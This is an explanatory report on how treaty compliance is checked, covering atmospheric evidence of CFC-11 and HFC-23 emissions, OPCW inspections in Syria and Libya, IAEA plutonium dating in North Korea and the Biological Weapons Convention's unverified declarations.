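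A one-box calculation estimates total global emissions but not where they came from. Air takes roughly a year to mix across the equator, so a higher concentration in the northern hemisphere points to northern sources. To narrow the location further, scientists use a model of the winds to work back from measured concentrations to the emissions that would explain them, a method called atmospheric inversion.

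A station near an industrial region records a steady background level of the gas, with sharp rises when the wind has crossed a source. For each reading, a computer simulates thousands of particles at the station and traces them back in time through the weather. The time the particles spend near the ground in each area shows how much a tonne of the gas emitted there would have raised the reading.

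For example, suppose Monday's air has crossed only region A, and every 1,000 tonnes emitted a year in A raises the reading by 2 ppt. Tuesday's air has crossed regions A and B, and every 1,000 tonnes a year from either raises it by 1 ppt. If the station records 10 ppt above background on Monday and 8 ppt on Tuesday, A must emit 5,000 tonnes a year and B 3,000.

Real inversions have many more areas and imperfect wind data, so different maps of emissions can fit the readings about equally well. Analysts therefore start from an initial estimate for each area and change it only as far as the readings require. If air from an area rarely reaches a station, the result for that area stays close to the initial estimate and is little better than a guess.

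### CFC-11 after the ban

Under the Protocol, developed countries had to phase out CFC-11 by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, with a few exemptions. By 2010, reported production was close to zero. CFC-11 still leaked from "banks", the gas that had been produced but not yet released. Most of this banked gas is in old foam, such as building insulation. Emissions should have fallen as the banks shrank.

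With a concentration of about 232 ppt and a lifetime of 52 years, CFC-11 would decline by about 4.5 ppt a year without new emissions. Leaks from banks slowed the actual decline, but its pace should have changed only gradually. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and his colleagues reported that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated that emissions had risen from 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 to 67,000 in 2014–2016. The difference in concentration between the hemispheres had also widened, which pointed to a source in the north.

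Old foam was an unlikely explanation. The shrinking bank of CFC-11 in foam could have added 13,000 tonnes a year only if it had started leaking much faster within a few years, for instance through a huge wave of demolition. Montzka's team calculated that changes in winds could explain only part of the slowdown. Factories make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride, and the process can also yield CFC-12. Later measurements showed that emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 from eastern China were higher than expected after 2013, then fell one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did. Crushing old foam would not release carbon tetrachloride, so this pattern suggests new production.

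In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced part of the increase to eastern China, using readings from Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, and the Japanese island of Hateruma. They found that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. Their two estimates of the global rise were 11,000 and 17,000 tonnes a year, so eastern China accounted for roughly 40 to 60 per cent of it. They saw no significant increase in other regions with suitable measurements, but much of the world had no such measurements, and no one has yet established where the rest of the rise came from.

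### The test from Taiwan

Adcock, Ashfold and colleagues tested this finding in *Investigation of East Asian emissions of CFC-11 using atmospheric observations in Taiwan*, using different air samples and a different method. Between 2014 and 2018 they filled 135 canisters with air on the Taiwanese coast in spring, when the wind often blows from mainland China, and analysed them in England. CFC-11 concentrations averaged 3 per cent above the background level in Hawaii and reached 272 ppt. They were higher when the air had spent more time over East China, with a correlation of 0.495, while no other region had a correlation above 0.3.

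To estimate emissions, they used the fact that samples with more CFC-11 also contained more of certain other industrial gases. If scientists already know the emissions of one of those gases, they can calculate:

CFC-11 emissions = other gas's emissions × (rise in CFC-11 ÷ rise in other gas) × ratio of molecular weights

Suppose CFC-11 rises by 0.2 ppt for each 1 ppt rise in chloroform, and eastern China emits 85,000 tonnes of chloroform a year. A molecule of CFC-11 is about 1.15 times as heavy as one of chloroform, so CFC-11 emissions would be 85,000 × 0.2 × 1.15, or about 19,600 tonnes a year.

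Using four such gases, Adcock and colleagues estimated that China emitted 19,000 ± 5,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year in 2014–2018, which was 7,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year more than in 2008–2011. The result supports Rigby's, but the two are not fully independent. Both teams used the British Met Office's wind model. Adcock's team also took its chloroform and carbon tetrachloride emissions from earlier work that relied on Gosan, and its 2008–2011 figures from other studies. The new air samples from Taiwan are the most independent part of the test, and they indicate much the same region.

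### China's response and the fall in emissions

In July 2018 EIA, a campaign group that also investigates refrigerant smuggling, reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted to using CFC-11 in foam. The Chinese government acknowledged some illegal production but objected that its inspectors had found only operations too small to explain the estimated emissions. This finding is weak evidence against the measurements, because inspectors can count only the workshops they find. Still, the objection identified a gap in the evidence, since nobody had traced thousands of tonnes of gas to particular producers.

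The government nevertheless inspected foam makers, closed illegal workshops and tightened its supervision of plants that produce carbon tetrachloride. By 2019, emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year, 10,000 below their 2014–2017 level and close to their level before 2013. These figures are averages from four inversion systems, and they changed little when scientists started from a different map of emissions.

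Enforcement probably contributed to the decline, but the timing leaves some doubt about how much. The earlier fall in carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 suggests that production began to decline in 2017–2018. The first paper on the slowdown appeared only in May 2018, so some producers may have stopped before the publicity began.

Emissions are also a poor guide to how much CFC-11 the producers made. Making rigid foam releases 4 to 25 per cent of the blowing agent immediately, and the rest stays in the foam. If the extra 7,000 tonnes a year all escaped during foam-making, manufacturers would have used 28,000 tonnes a year at the higher leakage rate and 175,000 at the lower one. Scientists estimate that the bank of unreleased CFC-11 in eastern China was up to 112,000 tonnes larger in 2019 than before 2013. Much of that gas will leak out over the coming decades, so future emissions could look like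 a new violation even without new production.

An inversion shows where the gas entered the air, but not who made it. The source could be a foam factory hundreds of kilometres from the workshop that produced the gas. The measurements also do not show what officials knew. Officials could have reached the near-zero production figure by honestly adding up the returns from licensed plants, or they could have known about the illegal workshops and ignored them.

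### HFC-23 and reported destruction

CFC-11 producers had omitted their output from the reports. Governments did report large quantities of HFC-23, but they also reported that factories had destroyed most of it. A factory generates 1 to 4 tonnes of HFC-23 for every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22 it makes, and it can burn the HFC-23, use it as feedstock or release it. Since 2020 the Kigali Amendment has required parties that have ratified it to destroy this waste gas "to the extent practicable".

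From 1995 to 2014, the emissions expected from reports differed from atmospheric estimates by an average of only 700 tonnes a year. By 2010, factories, mostly in China, were destroying up to about 10,000 tonnes a year under a UN carbon-credit scheme that paid for the destruction and had it verified. After 2014, a few developing countries reported much more destruction. Kieran Stanley and colleagues calculated in 2020 that, if those reports were right, global emissions should have fallen by 87 per cent between 2014 and 2017. Instead, emissions rose to a record level in 2018.

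Emissions have declined since, but Montzka and colleagues still found a gap of 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes in 2023. That year, global emissions equalled 1.1 per cent of HCFC-22 production, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 per cent according to the reports. The table compares atmospheric estimates for particular regions with what their governments reported.

| Region | Atmospheric estimate for 2023 (tonnes) | Reported emissions (tonnes) |
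|---|---|---|
| Eastern China | 5,600 ± 700 | 900 for all of China |
| South Korea | 230 ± 20 | Under 10 |
| Western Japan | 100 ± 70 | Under 10 for all of Japan |
| North Korea | 10 ± 10 | 8 |
| North-western Europe | 150 ± 40 | 20 (for 2022) |
| Australia | 25 | 55 |
| **World** | **14,200 ± 700** | **About 2,000** |

The reported figures are not fully comparable. The Asian figures come from reports to the Ozone Secretariat and cover only certain factories, while those for Europe and Australia come from reports to the UN climate convention and cover more kinds of source. The world figure is the atmospheric estimate minus the midpoint of the gap.

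Eastern China alone accounts for about 40 per cent of the global gap. However, emissions from north-western European countries were also about seven times what those countries reported. Australia reported more than atmospheric measurements suggested. Wealthy countries with well-staffed statistical offices can evidently report this gas inaccurately too, though the tonnages are much smaller.

Factories may have destroyed less HFC-23 than they claimed. The gap opened as reported destruction climbed, soon after most of the carbon-credit projects had ended. The data would also fit a new source that started around 2015, or a known one whose emissions governments had underestimated. Other known industrial sources, such as semiconductor plants and fire-protection systems, contribute only 600 to 2,700 tonnes a year. Some HFC-23 also forms in the air when other gases break down. Two laboratory studies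 in 2025 helped cut the upper limit for this to 215 tonnes, half the previous figure. Even with these sources included, the gap for 2023 is between 9,600 and 13,300 tonnes.

Much of the reported destruction must still have taken place if the reported quantities of waste gas are roughly right. Countries reported that they destroyed or used as feedstock 23,000 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2023. Even if false claims explained the whole gap of about 12,000 tonnes, factories would still have disposed of about 11,000 tonnes.

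The Protocol's members have repeatedly asked their advisers for more work on the discrepancy. The Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP, 2026) lists another report on HFC-23 for September 2026. *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (KT Press, 2026) reports that the issue came up again around the members' meeting in Kigali that November, with calls for better estimation, reporting and monitoring.

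### Carbon tetrachloride and sources nobody had to report

A large gap can also arise when every government has reported correctly. Carbon tetrachloride is now mainly a feedstock, and the Protocol bans almost all uses that would release it. In 2017 David Sherry and colleagues compared emissions of about 35,000 tonnes a year, estimated from atmospheric measurements, with the 3,000 tonnes expected from governments' reports. They then looked for sources that the reports did not cover.

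They attributed about 13,000 tonnes a year to plants that make chloromethanes and perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent. These plants produce carbon tetrachloride as a by-product, and some of it leaks. Leaks during feedstock use added about 2,000 tonnes, and old contaminated sites and chlorine plants may have added up to 10,000. The new total was 15,000 to 25,000 tonnes. Governments do not have to report such leaks under the Protocol, so a large part of the original gap was not evidence of false reporting.

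Another part of the gap came from the atmospheric calculation itself. Scientists had put the lifetime of carbon tetrachloride at 26 years, but later research found that oceans and soils absorb it more slowly, and raised the figure to about 32. At a concentration of 80 ppt, the atmosphere holds about 2.2 million tonnes. The one-box formula then gives:

2,200,000 ÷ 26 ≈ 85,000 tonnes removed a year

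2,200,000 ÷ 32 ≈ 69,000 tonnes removed a year

The longer lifetime therefore cuts the estimate of emissions by about 16,000 tonnes a year, even though no measurement or national report has changed. This shows that a gap between the atmospheric estimate and the reported figures can come from an error in either one. Misreporting may still explain some of the remaining gap, since illegal CFC-11 production probably accounted for some of the carbon tetrachloride from eastern China after 2013.

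Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) argue in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* that permitted industrial leaks are a substantial environmental problem in their own right. According to Scientific Frontline's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer* (2026), emissions from feedstock chemicals could delay the ozone layer's full recovery by about seven years. Since feedstock is exempt from the Protocol's limits, a country can contribute to this delay while complying with them and reporting accurately.

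Atmospheric evidence sometimes supports the official record. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents the fall in emissions as evidence that the phase-out succeeded.

### Where the stations are missing

Scientists can estimate a global total from a few remote sites, but they need stations downwind of a source to locate it. Gosan receives air from eastern China and the Korean peninsula, but little from western China. Montzka and colleagues found no atmospheric estimates of HFC-23 emissions since 2019 for Argentina, India, Mexico, Russia or the United States, although all five reported generating the gas in 2023. The regional estimates available for that year add up to only 6,100 tonnes, or 43 per cent of the global total.

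If their reports are roughly right, the five countries are unlikely to account for all of the remaining 8,100 tonnes. Together they declared generating 1,700 tonnes of HFC-23, about 7 per cent of what factories generated worldwide. Even if they had released all of it, about 6,400 tonnes would have no known location. That gas could come from parts of China beyond Gosan's range or from other industrial processes, or it could be HFC-23 that no government reported generating.

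Measurements within China have begun to fill part of the gap. Readings from a research institute in Guangzhou, in southern China, put HFC-23 emissions from eastern China at 6,700 ± 3,100 tonnes a year for 2021–2022. This agrees with the estimate from Gosan, although the uncertainty is too large for a precise test. Scientists have also published estimates from stations near Beijing and Hangzhou, but they cover different areas or periods, so they cannot simply be added together. A satellite instrument provides a separate check on the global trend, though it cannot identify individual factories. It has recorded an average increase of 1.03 ppt a year in the upper air since 2012, compared with 1.07 ppt at ground stations.

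Countries without stations often need outside money to build them. *Expanding the Watch*, from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), describes a trust fund that invites project proposals from developing countries and supports them as its budget allows. WMO and the UN Environment Programme are completing their latest scientific assessment of the ozone layer. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) lists the executive summary as available and the full report as due at the end of 2026.

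Britain and Switzerland routinely check their national greenhouse gas inventories against atmospheric measurements. Both publish atmospheric estimates for some gases beside the inventories they send to the UN climate convention, so readers can see where the two disagree. Britain uses a Met Office inversion, which infers emissions from readings at Mace Head, on Ireland's west coast, and other sites. Switzerland relies on a station on the Jungfraujoch, high in the Alps. The British government funds much of this work, so the check is not institutionally independent of the government. However, the stations' international network publishes its measurements, so scientists elsewhere can repeat the calculation with their own models.

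## Inspecting declared weapons and industrial sites

Atmospheric measurements can detect gases that escape by the thousand tonnes but not a sealed bomb in a bunker, so the Chemical Weapons Convention provides for on-site inspections. By July 2023, inspectors had verified the destruction of about 70,500 tonnes of chemical weapons, everything that eight countries had declared in the most dangerous category. They also visit ordinary chemical plants, because a factory that makes pesticides may have equipment that could make a nerve agent.

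### What inspectors find in factories

The OPCW's annual report for 2024 counts 5,072 industrial facilities open to inspection, in 80 countries. Inspectors made 200 visits that year.

| Type of facility | Open to inspection | Visited in 2024 | Share visited | Years to visit all at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 (warfare agents) | 28 | 11 | 39% | 2.5 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 5.5 |
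| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 3% | 37 |
| Other organic chemicals | 4,441 | 137 | 3% | 32 |

For plants in the last and largest class, the Convention gives the government 120 hours' notice and normally limits the visit to 24 hours. Inspectors tour the plant, compare its equipment and records with the declaration, and question the staff. They check whether the site does what the government declared and, above all, whether it makes any Schedule 1 chemical.

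No visit in 2024 ended with an "uncertainty", the OPCW's term for a doubt about compliance that inspectors could not settle. Eleven visits raised issues that needed further attention. In 108 visits, more than half the total, inspectors recommended that the government add information to its declaration. Errors in declarations led to three visits to plants that turned out not to be open to inspection.

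These results are fairly good evidence that declared plants are civilian factories, as governments say, even though the paperwork about them is often incomplete or wrong. But inspectors took samples on only six visits in 2024, compared with 11 in 2015 and none in 2021 or 2022. On other visits, they relied on what they could see and what the operator showed them. Equipment is harder to fake than records, but an operator with five days' notice has time to clean it.

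Inspectors can also miss violations because they visit only a small share of plants. Suppose that 97 of the 4,441 plants in the largest class, about 2 per cent, were breaking the rules, and that inspectors recognised every violation they saw. If the OPCW picked its 137 plants at random, it would still miss all 97 about one year in 20. Many years of clean results would make violations on this scale less likely, but the OPCW made only about 80 visits a year in 2020 and 2021, compared with 241 a year from 2015 to 2019.

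Routine inspections cover only declared plants, so they provide little evidence of whether a state's declaration is complete. An undeclared plant would have to be discovered by other means, such as an unexplained transfer discrepancy or another government's intelligence.

### A power that no government has used

The Convention covers undeclared sites through challenge inspections. Any member state that suspects a violation may ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member state, declared or not. The accused government has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its 41 members vote to do so within 12 hours.

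The accused government can still delay the inspectors by negotiating over the boundary of the area they want to see, and it can keep them out for up to 108 hours after they reach the country. It may also cover equipment or close rooms to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, provided it tries to answer the inspectors' questions some other way.

No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Convention took effect in 1997. The reasons are probably political as well as practical. An accuser may have to reveal how it learned of the site, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accused government can claim that they cleared it. The accuser may also expect a challenge in return. After nearly three decades without a request, the threat of an inspection is hard to take seriously, though it might still deter some governments.

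OPCW staff cannot start an inspection themselves. In March 2026, the Director-General called allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan's civil war a serious concern, but said that his staff had received no sufficiently substantiated request and had "no authority to act on its own initiative" (*Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026).

### Syria's declaration under Assad

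In Syria, inspectors had wider powers than the Convention normally gives them. Syria joined the Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed more than 1,400 people. The Executive Council's decision that year allowed the OPCW to inspect any site that another member state identified as part of the Syrian programme, unless the Director-General thought the inspection unwarranted.

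An international operation removed or disposed of 1,308 tonnes of chemical agents, according to *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination* (Kimball, 2026). Foreign facilities destroyed all the declared chemicals that left Syria in 2014, and the OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared.

From 2014, the OPCW's Declaration Assessment Team compared Syria's chemical weapons declaration with other evidence and asked the government to explain discrepancies. By the end of 2024, the OPCW had raised 26 issues and considered seven resolved. The other 19 involved "large quantities of potentially undeclared or unverified" agents and munitions.

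Under this questioning, the government amended its declaration 20 times. It added a production facility, four research and development facilities, activities involving six warfare agents, and a substantial quantity of munitions. Inspectors thus obtained real disclosures from a government that was hiding part of its programme. But each addition also showed that the previous version had been incomplete, and the government did not volunteer the rest.

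Progress then almost stopped. By November 2020 the OPCW had issued 86 monthly reports and held more than 20 meetings with Syrian officials, as al-bab's *'Outstanding issues' fuel suspicion that Syria is hiding chemical weapons* (2020) recounts. That July, the Executive Council had given Syria 90 days to settle every outstanding issue and declare its remaining weapons and the facilities behind three attacks in March 2017. Syria met none of these demands, and in April 2021 the member states suspended some of its rights, including its vote.

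The inspections of Syria's weapons laboratory, the Scientific Studies and Research Centre, show that legal access alone can achieve little. In 2016 the Executive Council ordered inspections twice a year at two of its sites, with access to every room and the right to take samples. Inspectors carried out the eleventh round in November 2024, by which time there should have been about 16. In 2018 they detected a chemical from a Schedule 2 group that includes ingredients and breakdown products of nerve agents. Six years later they still had no explanation sufficient to close the question. The sample showed that the chemical was present, but inspectors needed records and honest witnesses to learn who had made it, when, and in what quantity.

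Throughout this period the OPCW told its members that the declaration could not "be considered accurate and complete". This was more cautious than calling the declaration false, but few treaty secretariats are even this critical. Later discoveries confirmed the OPCW's judgement.

### What access, documents and witnesses added

Bashar al-Assad fled Syria on 8 December 2024, and OPCW teams began visiting sites in March 2025 with the new government's help. Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) says that more than 100 others may have been involved. By May 2026 the teams had visited over 20 locations, taken 19 samples and interviewed former weapons experts. The authorities had also handed over 34 boxes containing more than 50,000 pages of documents, and later another 7,500 pages.

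The new evidence included samples from corroded barrels buried at one site, which contained a warfare agent, and a second set of samples, which contained another. In August 2025, experts who had served under Assad also told inspectors about 75 undeclared cylinders, possibly chemical weapons, at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW asked the authorities to keep the cylinders where they were, and both sides postponed the visit because the area was unsafe. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. The authorities said that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. Inspectors saw parts at the scrapyard that may have come from the cylinders, and the government opened an investigation.

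The loss of the cylinders shows that physical evidence can disappear even under a cooperative government. A hostile government could move 75 cylinders in far less than the 108 hours allowed in a challenge inspection.

The largest find came in May 2026, when OPCW and Syrian teams found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets at several undeclared locations near the northern coast and in central Syria. They also found chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Arab 48's *Syria* (2026) reports that the Syrian delegation counted 54 bombs like those that Assad's forces used at Ltamenah in 2017, and 25 surface-to-surface munitions like those they used in Ghouta. Syria's envoy also reported sarin ingredients and hexamine, a stabiliser that Assad's forces are known to have used in making sarin, according to The National's *Syria finds remnants of Assad's chemical weapons* (2026).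 The OPCW confirmed the undeclared munitions, but it was still analysing the chemicals when it reported.

Governments drew different conclusions. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Analyzing 34 Sealed Boxes of Documents Handed Over from Syria* reports that a British diplomat told the UN Security Council that the find disproved Assad's claim to have had no active programme after 2014. The munitions show that his government kept weapons it should have declared, but not by themselves that it made new ones after 2014, although OPCW and UN investigators had already concluded that it used sarin in 2017.

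Russia, Assad's former ally, accused the OPCW of rushing to assign blame, according to the United Nations' *'Momentous Discovery' Marks 'Major Leap Forward' in Accountability for Syria's Chemical Weapons*. The objection has a reasonable basis, because the new government supplied the documents and much of the manpower, and it gained from discoveries that discredited its predecessor and helped it recover its rights at the OPCW. However, inspectors saw the munitions firsthand, and the find is consistent with issues they had been raising since 2014.

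In June 2026 Syria amended the declaration again, adding a production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a newly discovered chemical used to make nerve agents. The Executive Council restored Syria's rights in July. The UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that in August inspectors had confirmed that the stored items matched the new declaration and had watched the destruction of 42 aerial bombs (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* notes that these bombs were unfilled, so destroying them did not help account for missing agent. As of September, the OPCW still did not consider the declaration accurate and complete, and 19 issues remained open.

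In early November an OPCW team identified equipment that had probably been used to make or deploy chemical weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW praises Damascus's role in disposing of the legacy of Assad's programme* (2026). By then Syria said it had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents. But in October its foreign minister complained of landmines, damaged sites and records that Assad's officials had hidden or destroyed, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. Israeli air strikes after Assad's fall also hit chemical weapons sites. In Flatoff (2026), *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, Syria's envoy to the OPCW says he doubts that a fully accurate declaration will ever be possible.

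The 1,308 tonnes in Syria's original declaration probably included most of the agent it had in 2013, since the finds published so far are small by comparison. But nobody knows how much agent the 19 open issues involve, so any estimate of the exact share would be a guess. Small amounts can still matter, because Assad's forces needed only a small reserve of sarin to carry out the 2017 attacks.

### Libya's undeclared shells

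Libya's case is similar, except that the new authorities found the missing weapons much sooner. Muammar Gaddafi's government gave up its weapons programmes in December 2003 and joined the Convention in early 2004. It declared about 25 tonnes of sulphur mustard in bulk containers, more than 3,500 empty aerial bombs and well over a thousand tonnes of ingredients. OPCW inspectors verified these stocks, and by early 2011 Libya had destroyed roughly half of the mustard.

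Rebels overthrew Gaddafi in 2011. In November the new authorities told the OPCW that they had found more chemical weapons. Inspectors examined them in January 2012 at the Ruwagha depot, in the desert south of Sirte, where Libya also kept its declared mustard. The weapons were mainly mustard-filled artillery shells, more than 500 of them, with a few filled bombs.

The additional agent weighed less than a tenth of what Gaddafi's government had declared, but it included filled shells that soldiers could have fired at once. Libya's original declaration listed no filled munitions, and seven years of inspecting the declared containers had not revealed the shells. Libya had won wide praise for its voluntary disarmament, which may have made other governments less inclined to look for more.

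### North Korea's plutonium

In Libya and Syria, proof of the largest omissions came only after the governments changed. But inspectors can disprove a report while the government that wrote it is still in power, as they did with North Korea's 1992 nuclear declaration.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In May 1992 it sent its first report on nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged reactor fuel in a single campaign in 1990, far less than the several kilograms needed for a bomb.

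IAEA inspectors wiped cloths over equipment at the plant in Yongbyon and had laboratories analyse the dust. Freshly separated plutonium contains almost no americium-241. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, then slowly turns into it, with half of the atoms decaying every 14.3 years. The proportion of the two therefore gives the time since separation:

Americium-241 atoms ÷ plutonium-241 atoms ≈ 2^(years ÷ 14.3) − 1

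A ratio of 5 per cent means one year has passed, 10 per cent means two years, and 16 per cent means three. If North Korea had separated all its plutonium in one campaign, all the traces should have been about the same age. Instead, they indicated at least three campaigns, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. Mixing old and new dust could blur these ages, but it could not produce a range of ages from a single campaign.

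A second test had the same result. The mixture of plutonium isotopes depends on how long the fuel has been in the reactor, so plutonium left in the waste should match the plutonium extracted from the same fuel. The plutonium in the waste that North Korea presented did not match its declared plutonium product.

This was a stronger test than the sampling in Syria because North Korea could not alter the evidence of dates left by radioactive decay. Inspectors could show that the reported history was false without a cooperative witness. But they could not determine from the dust how much each campaign had produced. For that, the IAEA wanted samples from two sites that North Korea had not declared as nuclear. American satellite photographs suggested that these sites held waste from the earlier campaigns.

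In February 1993 the IAEA formally demanded a special inspection of both sites, using a power comparable to the chemical treaty's challenge inspection. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A year later it unloaded the reactor's fuel so quickly, and with so little record of where each rod had been, that the IAEA lost its best remaining chance to reconstruct how much plutonium the reactor had made. American intelligence agencies thought the missing amount might be enough for one or two bombs, but nobody outside North Korea has been able to verify that figure.

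## Biological weapons declarations that no one verifies

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons, but it has no inspectors who could take samples as the IAEA did in North Korea. Members instead send one another a yearly form, called a confidence-building measure (CBM) return, on their laboratories, disease outbreaks, vaccine plants and past weapons programmes. A support unit in Geneva collects and counts the returns. It had three staff until members agreed in 2022 to add a fourth.

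### What the forms ask and who reads them

Members agreed to the exchange in 1986 at one of the treaty's review conferences, which take place about every five years. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological ...* (2025) gives the aim as reducing "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". In 1991 members expanded the exchange from four topics to eight, adding past weapons programmes among others. The last revision, in 2011, was minor. Returns are due on 15 April and cover the previous calendar year.

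| Form | What it asks for | Outside records that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| A, part 1 | Research centres and high-containment laboratories | Scientific papers, building permits |
| A, part 2 | Biological defence programmes | Budgets, contracts, press investigations |
| B | Unusual outbreaks of disease | Health agencies' and doctors' reports |
| C | Policy on publishing research | Databases of scientific papers |
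| E | Laws and regulations | Published statutes |
| F | Offensive and defensive programmes since 1946 | Archives, former staff, old sites |
| G | Plants that make human vaccines | Medicine regulators' licences |

The treaty text does not mention the returns. The 1986 conference called them "politically binding", and governments still disagree about whether that makes them compulsory. In *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (United Nations, 2025), a transcript of a members' meeting, the head of the support unit says that returns are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification". The returns therefore have a weaker legal status than the declarations that chemical weapons inspectors check.

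Every member government can read every return, but the public can read a return only if the government that filed it agrees. About 65 per cent of the returns filed by mid-August 2025 were restricted to governments. Few officials seem to use their access. At a workshop in late 2024, the unit polled about 60 of the officials responsible for the returns. Of these, 7 per cent, or about four people, said they regularly read other countries' returns, and 29 per cent said they never did.

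The unit has neither the staff nor the authority to analyse the returns. Governments may submit them in any of six languages, and by one estimate human translation would cost about $1 million a year, nearly half the Convention's budget. A government that reads another's return and doubts it can ask that government about it, but there is no routine procedure for doing so.

### Missing, empty and false returns

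Participation has improved. The number of returns first exceeded half the membership in 2021 and reached a record 113 in 2024. By 12 September 2025, 108 of the 189 members had filed that year, and the unit expected another record. Sixty-seven had met the April deadline, up from 39 in 2020. Over the same period, the number of members that had never filed fell from 62 to 35.

These counts are even less informative than the Montreal Protocol's reporting rate, because a government counts as a participant even if it files only one form, or part of one. Some members encourage newcomers to start that way because they reasonably think some information is better than none.

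A government that ticks "nothing to declare" on the cover page makes a statement that could be false, unlike one that files no return. But the tick doesn't show whether an official asked the health ministry about vaccine plants and found none, or never asked. The cover page also has a "nothing new to declare" option, which carries forward the previous return's answers, including any mistakes. The support unit has noticed that governments fill in this page in different ways, so even a simple count of empty forms is hard to interpret.

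For *BWC confidence-building measures* (2024), Shearer, Potter and colleagues interviewed 53 people about the returns, 38 of them from national delegations. Many worried about false or missing information, and some thought governments were unlikely to report anything incriminating or not already discoverable by others. They also described innocent causes of these problems, such as different ideas of what counts as "biodefence". The researchers chose interviewees for their expertise, and many invitees did not take part, so the interviews are evidence of what specialists suspect rather than a measure of how often returns are wrong.

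### Soviet and Russian statements

When the exchange began in 1987, the Soviet Union was secretly running the largest known biological weapons programme, in breach of a treaty it had helped to write. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian network of institutes and factories the government had set up in the early 1970s.

An accident in April 1979 had already given other countries grounds for suspicion. At least 66 people died of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and their delegation repeated this at the 1986 conference that created the declarations. Matthew Meselson and colleagues later visited the city, interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been during the day. In 1994 they reported that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from a military laboratory. Animals had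 died in villages further along the same line, which matched the wind direction on 2 April 1979. A cloud of spores from the laboratory would have produced this pattern, but contaminated meat sold around the city would not.

Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, gave the first detailed account of the programme after defecting to Britain in 1989. He described work on weapons, including plague. Britain and the United States protested privately, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Soviet officials maintained that the work was defensive. *The Dead Hand* (2009), by the journalist David Hoffman, draws on papers kept by Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party official, which show that the leadership knew of the programme and discussed how to hide it.

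Russian President Boris Yeltsin banned offensive biological weapons work in April 1992 and said in May that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. That year, governments had to describe past programmes in their declarations for the first time, and Russia acknowledged offensive work from 1946 to March 1992. It did so only after a defection, foreign pressure and a change of government. In August 2025, Russia said it had taken part in the exchange of declarations every year since 1987. If so, Moscow filed about five declarations while the programme was still running.

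American and British officials considered Russia's 1992 account of the Soviet programme incomplete. Ken Alibek, formerly Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States that year and described production on a scale of many tonnes. Some of his claims remain unconfirmed, but physical evidence supports his account of large-scale production. At Stepnogorsk, in newly independent Kazakhstan, American teams saw and later helped dismantle a plant with ten fermenters of 20,000 litres each. On an island in the Aral Sea, specialists found live anthrax spores where the Soviet military had buried its stocks.

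In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to exchange visits to settle the remaining doubts. The arrangement broke down in the mid-1990s before any foreign team had entered Russia's main military biological laboratories. The US State Department says in its compliance reports that Russia's declarations have never satisfactorily shown whether it destroyed or converted the whole programme. In recent years the department has also accused Russia of keeping an offensive programme, which Russia denies. The public evidence for this accusation is much thinner than the evidence about the Soviet period.

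### How inspectors exposed Iraq's programme

Iraq signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but ratified it only in 1991, so it did not have to submit declarations while it was making biological weapons. It made its false statements to the United Nations, which had ordered it to disclose and give up its weapons after the 1991 Gulf War. In April 1991 Iraq said it had no biological weapons. That August it admitted to some military research, but still denied making any weapons.

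UN inspectors asked foreign companies what they had sold to Iraq. The suppliers' records showed that in 1988 Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraq said that its hospitals needed the material for diagnosis, but they used less than 200 kilograms a year, so 39 tonnes would have lasted them about 195 years. The inspectors could not account for about 17 tonnes of it.

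On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin in bulk. The main site was Al Hakam, which Iraq had described as an animal feed factory. The next month Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had overseen the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted filling 25 missile warheads and more than 150 bombs with biological agents.

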